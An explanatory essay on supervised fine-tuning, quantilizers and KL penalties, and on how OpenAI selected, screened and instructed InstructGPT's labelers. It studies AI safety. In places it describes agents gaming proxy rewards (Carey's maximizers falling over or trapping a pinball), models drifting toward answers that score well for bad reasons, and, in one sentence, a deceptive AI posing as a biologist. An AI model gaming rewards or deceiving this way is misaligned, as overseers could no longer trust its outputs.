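# Choosing, instructing and checking the people who write fine-tuning demonstrations, and whether they can be trusted as a safe human baseline

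## What does the quantilizer argument require of the human it copies?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a language model. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from a huge sample of the internet. This model continues a passage fluently but often doesn't do what a user asks. The developer then pays people, usually contractors, to write good answers to sample prompts, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The people are called labelers (some sources call them annotators or trainers), their answers are called demonstrations, and the resulting model is called the SFT model.

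Developers use SFT because it makes models follow instructions, but some safety researchers also hope it can limit harm. If a machine does only what a reasonably harmless person might have done, it should cause about as much harm as that person, and if it strays from the person's behaviour by a limited amount, the extra harm should be limited too. Jessica Taylor proved a version of the second claim in a 2016 paper on the quantilizer, a hypothetical agent that picks at random among the better things a human might do. The *Quantilization* reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong presents the design as more of a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build. The theorem still matters in practice because ordinary language-model training includes something roughly like a quantilizer, in which the human being copied is a contractor answering a prompt.

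### How labelers' writing becomes an anchor

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions.

In the first, labelers wrote demonstrations. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some of which the labelers made up and the rest of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that each token (a word or a piece of one) of the labeler's answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. This raises the probability of whatever the labeler wrote, whether it was wise or careless.

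In the second step, labelers ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much labelers would like the answer.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model, starting out as a copy of the SFT model, generated answers to new prompts, and the algorithm pushed it towards answers with a higher reward. A reward model is only an estimate, and a language model under enough pressure to score well drifts towards answers that score well for bad reasons. To hold this in check OpenAI added a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), so that training maximized the average of

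$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi^{RL}$ the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi^{SFT}$ the probability that the SFT model gives to it, and $\beta$ a number that OpenAI chose to set the strength of the penalty. If the new model makes some answer ten times as likely as the SFT model did, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the answer has to earn 2.3β more reward to pay for it. An answer that the SFT model would almost never give is expensive. One that it gives often is nearly free.

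The labelers' writing teaches the model what an answer looks like, and the resulting model then serves as the baseline that reinforcement learning is penalized for moving away from. That baseline also reflects the internet text GPT-3 was trained on, because it is GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' answers to 13,000 prompts. The default InstructGPT models had an extra term in their objective that rewarded them for continuing to predict pretraining text well, which OpenAI added to stop them from getting worse at standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call the version without that term "PPO", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it is the simpler case to reason about.

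### The quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a utility estimate and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives the probability of each possible action, and we assume it is reasonably safe to draw from. The utility estimate ranks the actions. The agent goes down the ranking from the best action until the base probabilities add up to $q$, discards everything below, and draws at random from what is left in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes a human's actions, an agent with $q$ = 0.01 acts as the human would in the top one per cent of cases by estimated utility. With $q$ = 1 it simply imitates the human. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that takes the highest-scoring action the human could conceivably have taken.

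A quantilizer doesn't simply maximize the utility estimate because the estimate leaves things out. The harm it omits for an action is that action's hidden cost, $c(a)$, which we assume for now is never negative. Nobody can compute this cost, but the theorem still limits it, with a two-line proof.

Let $b(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Every action that survives the cut keeps its base probability, scaled up by $1/q$ so that the total comes to one again; an action on the boundary may keep less, and all the others drop to zero. Hence, for every action,

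$$Q(a) \le \frac{b(a)}{q}$$

Multiply both sides by the hidden cost and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a b(a)\,c(a)$$

The only guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a labeler's answers does serious hidden harm, which we count as 1, and the rest do none. The labeler's expected hidden harm is then 0.0001 per answer. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 samples from the top-scoring one per cent of those answers, so its expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that, or one harmful answer in a hundred. The actual rate depends on how the harmful answers score. If they are spread evenly across the scores, one per cent of them make the cut, and the rate stays at one in 10,000. If they all score below the cut, the rate is zero. The rate reaches the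 bound only if they all score above the cut, because the selection then discards 99 per cent of the harmless answers and none of the harmful ones.

| Fraction *q* | Hidden cost if harmful answers are spread evenly over scores | Hidden cost if all harmful answers score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

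In the bottom right cell, an agent built from a human who does harm once in 10,000 answers does harm every time, which is consistent with the theorem.

A quantilizer could also cut off the very top of the ranking, but this requires knowing where in the ranking the harm lies. The theorem was appealing because it required no such knowledge. One commenter under *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), a question on LessWrong, accepts the cutoff if most disasters come from freak actions at the 99.99th percentile and the task needs only the 99th. The cutoff may work for stacking blocks.

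The same cap holds for drawing $N$ answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score, which is easy to do. This method can return a given answer only if it appears among the $N$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the answer's base probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $N$ times the base's.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best one can do under a limit of this kind, according to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a research fellow. If an agent gives any action more than $1/q$ times its base probability, it exceeds the bound in the worst case, where all of the hidden cost sits on that action. To guarantee the bound against every possible hidden cost, an agent therefore has to keep each action within that cap, and the most useful way to do so is to give the highest-ranked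 actions as much probability as the cap allows.

MIRI reports that Taylor herself identified two weaknesses, one of which is repetition. Suppose a system makes twenty choices in a row and quantilizes each with $q$ = 0.5, so that any single choice is at most twice as likely as under the base. A particular sequence of twenty choices can then be about a million times as likely as under the base. If the harm comes from one particular combination, such as a plan whose individual steps look innocent, the cap on single choices gives almost no protection. If the harm comes from separate bad choices that simply add up, the factor remains 2, but the total harm still grows with the number of choices. Over a million answers, the labeler in the example would produce about 100 harmful ones, and the quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 could produce up to 10,000.

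The argument's other weakness appears when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The bound requires that hidden costs are never negative. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, the human's average may look fine because the benefits offset the harms, but a quantilizer can keep the harms while discarding the benefits.

### Why a KL penalty gives less

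The KL penalty in InstructGPT limits a different quantity from quantilization, although both methods start from a model of human behaviour and discourage departures from it.

For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi^{SFT}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is the SFT model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

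That exponential has no fixed ceiling like $1/q$. Suppose the SFT model gives an answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by 10β. Its weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and after normalization its probability is roughly 69 per cent. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 could never have raised it above one per cent. If rewards lie in a known range of width $R$, the increase is capped at a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, but this cap follows from the reward scale and the training settings, and nobody picks it in advance as a safety margin. The formula also describes only the optimum. Real training stops short of it, and in the default InstructGPT models the pretraining term shifts it.

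*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats exponential reweighting and quantilization as two cases of penalizing Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, with a parameter α. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence, an average of log probability ratios, and penalizing it gives exponential reweighting. At α = ∞ it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and penalizing it gives a quantilizer. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay moderate even when one rare answer becomes thousands of times more likely, while the largest ratio must be at least as large as that increase.

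The labelers' conduct matters more when a developer uses a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of a rare bad habit in the demonstrations by at most a number known beforehand. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier may depend on how highly the reward model scores the habit, with no limit known beforehand.

### Which human did the authors have in mind?

MIRI's account of Taylor's paper includes no requirement that the human be trustworthy or screened, although people who discuss these arguments often speak of a trustworthy human. The base distribution "might, for example", be a set of actions, each weighted by how likely a human is to perform it. The result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and the human contributes predictability.

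MIRI's examples fit that reading. A maximizer told to cut cancer rates may raise the rate of some other fatal illness so that patients die of that first. This plan is improbable under the base distribution, so a quantilizer seldom chooses it. The same goes for seizing control of resources. This works even if the people being copied aren't especially good, because ordinary people almost never do such things. MIRI adds that the approach depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution.

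Adam Jermyn set a stricter requirement in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), writing that quantilizers need a base distribution "that we trust", meaning one we could sample many times without ever getting a bad output. He considered building this distribution from a language model trained on human text. Since nobody can write such a distribution down explicitly, he proposed prompting the model by telling it that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, then letting it describe what that person would do. He recognized that the model might instead portray someone who isn't so good but believes himself to be, because that person would also fit the prompt.

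Jermyn was also sceptical of the trade-off as a whole. A single draw from the good person's actions is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, since both are rare for good people. Lowering $q$ makes both more likely. It also raises the possibility of outputs that no human would produce, such as those of a deceptive AI posing as a capable biologist. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each output requires about $1/q$ samples, so at $q$ = 0.01 the system generates a hundred answers and discards ninety-nine.

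A commenter on his post, however, considered the trade-off between filtering and safety minor compared with the danger that the training distribution was never safe in the first place. That seems right, and it is the reason to look closely at contractors. The developer controls the factor $1/q$, but the quantity it multiplies comes from a labeling operation.

More recently, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, called the demonstrator the "trusted policy", which a developer would ideally use as the reference for a KL penalty. They assumed that the demonstrator was worth staying close to and examined what happens when a learned approximation takes the demonstrator's place.

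The inequality requires the expected hidden cost of the base distribution to be low enough to remain small after being multiplied by $1/q$. It doesn't require the base to be a human, a good person or a trusted policy, which are the three descriptions the literature offers. Good character may help keep the hidden cost low but can't guarantee it. A conscientious writer who confidently repeats an outdated drug dosage has a high hidden cost, while an indifferent one who sticks to harmless boilerplate has a low one. The expected cost is also an average over everyone who wrote demonstrations. Suppose one contractor in forty writes a harmful answer one time in a hundred, the other thirty-nine never do, and all write equally much. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer has a cost of 0, the average is 0.00025, and with $q$ = 0.01 the bound is 0.025.

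### When quantilizing helps, and one test with human players

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when quantilization beats pure imitation and pure maximization. He splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the machine has, and an implicit reward, which it lacks. A negative implicit reward is a hidden cost. He calls demonstrations "k-adequate" if the demonstrator's average implicit reward is no worse than −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but must then respect it in his demonstrations. Without a condition of this sort, no strategy can guarantee anything.

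What the best strategy is then depends on which surprises are possible.

If the implicit reward has an upper limit, so that actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance. Taylor covered the case where the limit is zero, and Carey extended it to any positive limit. If demonstrators' actions can have a hidden benefit of up to $B$, the worst-case hidden loss grows by $B(1-q)/q$, which is 99 times $B$ for $q$ = 0.01. A writer whose answers do a lot of unmeasured good therefore weakens the guarantee, because the agent may lose the good and keep whatever harm it was offsetting.

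If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee than anything in between. Maximization is better when the worst possible hidden loss is small, and imitation is better when the demonstrator's average loss is even smaller relative to what maximization would gain. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

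It is hard to say which case applies to a language model's answers. An assistant that explains a symptom can do unmeasured good as well as unmeasured harm, and neither has an obvious limit. A commenter on Jermyn's post objected that the guarantee vanishes if hidden costs have no upper bound, and Jermyn doubted that useful bounds exist. The inequality requires only that the base distribution's average cost be finite. But the objection still matters, because when a single answer can do unlimited harm, no sample of past answers can establish that the average is low, even if none of them did any harm.

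Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In each task, the explicit reward was a flawed stand-in for the true goal.

In Mountain Car, where a car must escape a valley, the stand-in was how far right the car was, and the experimenter played 901 rounds by hand. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward, the stand-in was how far it leaned forward, and Carey and a student volunteer together produced 3,835 demonstrations. In Video Pinball, the stand-in was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The true goal was that score minus a penalty for the trick, and Carey took 380 games from a public dataset.

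The maximizers gamed all three stand-in rewards. In Hopper, for example, the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goal in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger $q$ did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because the hidden reward there could never be above zero. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the maximizers but overstates the results against imitation. The paper's methods text also gives values of $q$ between 0.125 and 0.5, a range that excludes the value used in the one clear success over imitation.

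Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The learner sees only a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour, and it only approximates a quantilizer. Both apply to language models. The tests are small, with five training runs per setting, and a video-game player losing points is a very mild example of hidden cost. They show that demonstrations can restrain a machine from exploiting a bad reward, but not who should give the demonstrations.

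### Four requirements

Four things have to hold for the theorem to apply to a model that learned from contractors. This list is an interpretation of the theorem and of the steps needed to apply it to a real system, not part of the theorem itself.

1. The writer's behaviour has a low hidden cost.
2. The writer's errors are not concentrated among the answers that score highest.
3. The demonstrations cover the situations in which the system will act.
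4. The model reproduces the writer's behaviour.

The inequality depends on the premise that hidden cost is low, and the required level is stricter than everyday standards suggest. A developer who wants at most one harmful answer in a thousand from a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 needs writers who do harm at most once in 100,000 answers, unless something is known about where the harm falls. This is hard to check by inspection. When an auditor reads $n$ independent demonstrations and finds no harmful one, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/$n$. For a set the size of InstructGPT's, about 13,000, that limit is 0.00023. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.023, so even if an audit of every demonstration found no harm, the bound would still allow one harmful answer in 43. This also assumes that the auditor can recognize harm by reading the demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues at first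 asked labelers to judge whether a model's output was potentially harmful, but stopped because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text.

The theorem holds wherever the writers' errors fall, but the expected cost comes close to $1/q$ times the base cost only if the errors are concentrated in highly rewarded answers. Unless the base cost is tiny, a developer needs the errors to be spread out, and there is reason to fear that they aren't. The same team of contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations and ranked the answers that trained its reward model. If the team shares a misconception, or a weakness for confident prose, its members will write answers with that flaw and also rank such answers highly. The flaw is then both present in the anchor and highly rewarded, which makes the bound tight, and under a KL penalty there isn't even a fixed bound. Careless slips are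 less worrying than sincere mistakes, because another labeler is more likely to notice a slip and mark the answer down.

Coverage matters because the guarantee compares the system with a human in the same situation. Carey gives the extreme case, in which a strategy takes an action that the demonstrator never takes and its worst-case performance has no lower limit. A language model gives some probability to nearly every string of text, so the failure is usually less extreme. Given a prompt unlike any the labelers answered, it still produces a distribution over answers, but that distribution comes from pretraining and extrapolation, without any labeler's example of good conduct on such a prompt. InstructGPT's data was over 96 per cent English, and OpenAI told labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The resulting models could often answer questions about code, and sometimes followed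 instructions in other languages, though such prompts were very rare in fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably count this as promising generalization. For a safety argument that relies on the writers, it is also a concern, because the system acts with some competence where nobody demonstrated how to act well.

The quantilizer argument concerns the human's distribution, but the system samples from a model of that distribution, and the two can differ even when the writers are careful and coverage is broad. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a human and a machine that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, where the machine can't use the human's method. The machine's imitation of the human will then mostly fail to solve the puzzles, and so will a quantilizer built on that imitation. An agent with a KL penalty may succeed by using a different method, but then its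 resemblance to the human is no longer evidence of anything.

InstructGPT's own anchor shows a smaller gap of the same kind. OpenAI trained its SFT models on the demonstrations for sixteen passes, although after the first pass they were already getting worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't seen. It continued because more training improved both reward model scores and human preference ratings, and it chose the final SFT model by its reward score. This is a sensible way to get a better assistant, but it means OpenAI chose the model that stands in for "the human" by how well its answers scored rather than by how closely it matched the labelers' writing. Some optimization had therefore already gone into the baseline before the KL penalty began to measure distance from it.

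## How did OpenAI choose the people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations?

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. The test and the close supervision of the contractors grew out of two earlier projects in which OpenAI paid labelers to judge summaries. The first project went badly, so OpenAI changed how it worked with labelers.

### Two summarization projects

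*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used labelers from Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages them for AI developers. Each labeler read a Reddit post or a news article with four summaries and picked the best. A model trained on these choices copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Yet labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick to do, and wrote that they had failed to detect this.

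Scale was already filtering its workers by mixing test items into the ordinary work and dropping freelancers who did badly on them, but the right answers to those items came mostly from a few trusted Scale labelers who agreed with one another. When the researchers later checked a sample of the Reddit items, two labelers picked the same summary out of four 46 per cent of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38 per cent, and two researchers 61 per cent. The 38 per cent figure has a margin of 5 points, so the gap between 46 and 38 is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if the labelers shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use.

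Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used their own judgement as the standard for labelers. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and did a paid training round on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, the labeler learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

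The researchers kept checking the labelers during the main work. Each labeler got 10 to 20 per cent of their questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers with one another, and the researchers occasionally did the task themselves. They also ran a chat room and office hours, sometimes went over disagreements with a labeler in a one-on-one video call, and fired the lowest performers.

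On a subset of two-way comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 per cent of the time (the margins are one standard error, and guessing would give 50 per cent). The gap had closed since 2019, when labelers agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other.

Some of the team's other results cast doubt on agreement as a measure of quality. The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion raises agreement whether or not it improves judgement. Leaving out the labels of workers with poor agreement rates also did not make the reward model more accurate.

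The labelers in this project only judged summaries. The SFT model learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and OpenAI filtered these by forum, length and profanity. OpenAI had therefore developed its process for picking and supervising people who judged, but InstructGPT's labelers had to write demonstrations as well.

### The four criteria

InstructGPT's prompts covered far more than summaries, and some involved sensitive or controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. They scored candidates from Upwork and Scale AI on four criteria described in the paper's appendix.

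One criterion was agreement on sensitive text. Candidates read prompts and answers and flagged any that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. The researchers had labeled the same items, and a candidate's score was the rate of agreement with them. The score doesn't cover harm that stirs no feelings, such as a wrong figure in an answer about tax. It also depends on the mix of items, which the paper doesn't give. If three-quarters of them were sensitive, a candidate who flagged everything without reading would score 75 per cent.

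Candidates also ranked several model answers to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. This measures whether candidates share the researchers' taste, so it counts against a candidate who spots an error the researchers missed.

The only writing in the test was a small set of replies to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers marked each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the marks. This score is the most relevant criterion for choosing people to write demonstrations, but a high average doesn't rule out an occasional harmful reply. A candidate with five 7s and one 1 would average 6. The test was also unlike most of the job. Labelers marked 0.9 per cent of the SFT training prompts they annotated for sensitive content as sensitive, compared with 6.9 per cent of the prompts used for rankings. The median demonstration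 for a contractor-written prompt was 18 tokens long, or about one sentence.

Finally, OpenAI asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many areas. The appendix does not describe any check on the answers.

| Criterion | Who set the standard | Soft cutoff |
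|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Researchers' own labels | 75% agreement |
| Ranking model answers | Researchers' own rankings | 75% agreement |
| Replies to sensitive prompts | Researchers' marks | 6 out of 7 on average |
| Topics the candidate can judge | The candidate | None |

The cutoffs were only guides. Ouyang and colleagues made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results, because the last criterion is itself subjective. They may well have rejected a candidate who wrote five perfect replies and one terrible one, or accepted one who agreed with them 70 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates or test items.

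Even the agreement scores are less reliable when the test has few items. Suppose the ranking test had 20 two-way comparisons and a candidate needed 15 matches to pass. Someone whose true agreement rate is 65 per cent would pass about one time in four, and someone whose true rate is 75 per cent would fail 38 per cent of the time. With 100 comparisons and the same 75 per cent pass mark, the weaker candidate would pass only about one time in fifty.

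The test did not measure honesty or knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do, which helps only if labelers know their limits and admit them.

The screening also did not measure how carefully someone works when nobody is looking, since applicants know that the employer will read their answers. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, found this problem when they screened 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the qualification test, workers judged three summaries on six qualities each. The 26 who made at most one mistake went on to a further batch that took about an hour, and 12 finished it. One of the 12 submitted most of that batch in less time than a person normally needs to read the articles, and so had apparently stopped reading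 them after passing a demanding test.

### The labelers OpenAI did not screen

OpenAI hired another group of labelers from the same vendors but didn't give them the screening test or use them to produce training data. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether people outside the original team would prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and the new group did, at about the same rate as the team. The results can also be used to compare screened and unscreened labelers, although that wasn't the experiment's purpose.

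Unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time, and screened labelers 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent (95 per cent intervals). If the two estimates are independent, the 4.7-point difference has a margin of about 2 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

These rates measure how often labelers agree with each other, but OpenAI had selected for agreement with its researchers, so the rates can't establish that the screening was useless or harmful. Two labelers might each match the researchers on 75 per cent of two-way comparisons. If they differ from the researchers on the same items, they always agree with each other. If their errors are independent, they agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and if their errors never overlap, 50 per cent. A rise in agreement between labelers may therefore mean that both match the researchers more often or that they share a habit,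 as the labelers in 2019 may have done. Expertise doesn't guarantee high agreement either. On one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, three researchers in the field agreed with each other less than the screened crowd workers did.

OpenAI's screened team might also have disagreed more because OpenAI had tried to assemble people who knew different topics and cultural groups, and such people may well see the same answer differently. The comparisons may also have differed in difficulty. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest. A somewhat harder set of comparisons could therefore produce a gap of five points even if the two groups of labelers were alike.

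The comparison also doesn't show that the screening worked, because it measures how often people agreed when ranking answers, while the safety argument depends on what they write. To test the screening, OpenAI would have had to ask both groups to answer the same prompts, then have raters count the harmful answers without knowing who wrote them. But the unscreened group wrote no demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues did find that screening had a large effect on how much workers agreed with each other. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a later task, eight workers who had passed the screening reached 0.534, while workers from the open marketplace reached 0.080. Some of that gap probably reflects the poor quality of the open marketplace, since 62 of the original 200 candidates had failed a simple attention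 check. Upwork and Scale AI may have sent OpenAI better candidates, in which case screening would have made less difference.

The study then compared the screened workers' scores on 50 items with expert judgement. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is consistent with a strong relationship or none. The study therefore showed that these workers were consistent, but left open whether they were correct. They had matched the experts almost perfectly on the qualification test, so even a good score against an expert answer key is weak evidence of how well someone will do a different task later.

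### What a short test can rule out

Suppose the test had gone as well as it possibly could, and a candidate wrote $n$ replies of which none was harmful. If the candidate's true rate of harmful replies is $p$, and each reply is an independent draw, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of about $3/n$, which applies to a hiring test just as it does to an audit of finished demonstrations, is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

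$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a disaster and are inclined to call it safe.

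| Replies, none harmful | Upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Thirty clean replies would be a respectable hiring test, but they would not rule out a candidate who writes a harmful answer one time in ten. The last row shows a rate of one harmful answer in 100,000, which a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 needs to do harm at most once in a thousand answers. At five minutes a reply, a candidate would need 25,000 hours to demonstrate that rate, or about twelve years of full-time work.

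A person who does harm once in 1,000 answers has a 97 per cent chance of answering 30 test items without doing harm, compared with 99.97 per cent for a person who does harm once in 100,000. A test this short will almost never separate the two, although copying the first person would do 100 times as much harm on average. That limitation matters little to an employer who wants a competent team, but it matters a great deal in an argument that multiplies the labelers' rate of harm by 100.

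However, after 30 clean replies, the upper limit of one in ten should not be read as an estimate of how often the candidate really does harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that haven't happened yet, argues for using all prior knowledge and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. OpenAI knew a good deal about ordinary contractors before it tested anyone, and most of them do not write dangerous answers to requests for a slogan or a book list. But such knowledge would have to be very precise to support a figure like one in 100,000, and the screening test adds almost nothing to it at that scale.

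The test prompts also had an advantage over a random sample of prompts from the job, because the researchers chose them to be difficult. If a harmful reply is ten times as likely on a test prompt as on an ordinary one, 30 clean replies limit the ordinary rate to 1 per cent instead of 10. This reasoning covers only the kinds of harm that the prompts, which were about sensitive subjects, could bring out. It also assumes that the markers recognized every harmful reply. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a report that no harm occurred. OpenAI's researchers read the replies for tone and judgement, so they could have given full marks to a fluent reply with a mistake in pharmacology.

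### The case for the screen

A short test is much better at removing people who fail often than people who fail rarely. Suppose that one candidate in five is careless and writes a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time, and that the rest do so 0.1 per cent of the time. If OpenAI hired everyone, about 11 answers in 1,000 would be harmful. If it hired only those who wrote 30 test replies with no harmful ones, which might take each candidate a few hours, most of the careless candidates would fail and the figure would fall to under 4 in 1,000. The careless people who passed would make up about a twentieth of the team and write nearly three-quarters of the remaining harmful answers.

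Besides testing candidates, OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who worked full-time. New labelers went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A researcher who answers a labeler's questions for months learns things that no entrance test would reveal, including whether the labeler asks when unsure. Stiennon and colleagues had already shown that this kind of contact can lead labelers to agree with researchers as much as researchers agree with each other.

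Contact of this kind could make up for the shortness of the test if somebody systematically read what the labelers wrote. Divided evenly among 40 people, InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 training prompts come to about 320 each. If a researcher had read all 320 of one labeler's demonstrations and found none harmful, the upper limit on that person's rate of harmful demonstrations would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues report no such review, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, for cost reasons. OpenAI's later paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes occasional checks on how likely other labelers were to criticize a person's demonstrations.

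The close contact also weakens the quantilizer argument. OpenAI chose people who agreed with its researchers, trained them further and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This should remove many individual errors, but nobody has a reason to object to a false belief that everyone in the chat room holds. The errors that remain are therefore more alike, and shared errors are the most likely to score well with the reward model.

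## What were labelers told to write, and is following guidelines the same as acting well?

OpenAI's researchers gave InstructGPT's labelers written guidelines for each task on what counted as a good answer, and kept revising them as they found confusing or inconsistent passages. A demonstration therefore records what someone wrote under an employer's instructions, but the quantilizer argument treats it as a record of how a reasonably harmless person behaves. That assumption holds if the guidelines ask for harmless behaviour and the writer follows them, but it can fail if the guidelines contain a mistake or ask for something the writer would normally refuse to do.

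### What guidelines specify

A labeler first has to work out what the user wants. Some prompts state the task directly, such as a request for a story about a wise frog. Others give several film reviews, each followed by a label such as "positive", and then one review with no label, so the user presumably wants the missing label. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer the intention as best they could, but labelers saw only the text of the prompt, not where the answer would appear. Labelers checked some of the SFT training prompts for ambiguity and marked 5.1 per cent of those as ambiguous. Misreadings were probably rarer in the demonstrations than in the rankings, because labelers had made up 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT training prompts, and someone who invents a task usually knows its purpose.

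Guidelines also define the qualities of a good answer and rank them. In OpenAI's published guidelines, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, a truthful one is accurate and doesn't mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Some rules are very specific, such as that an answer shouldn't assume "football" means American football, or that a polite reply to an email shouldn't invent an excuse.

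The instructions could not cover every case, so labelers asked the researchers about doubtful ones in the chat room. In a voluntary survey that about half the team answered, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do, though clear instructions can still be wrong.

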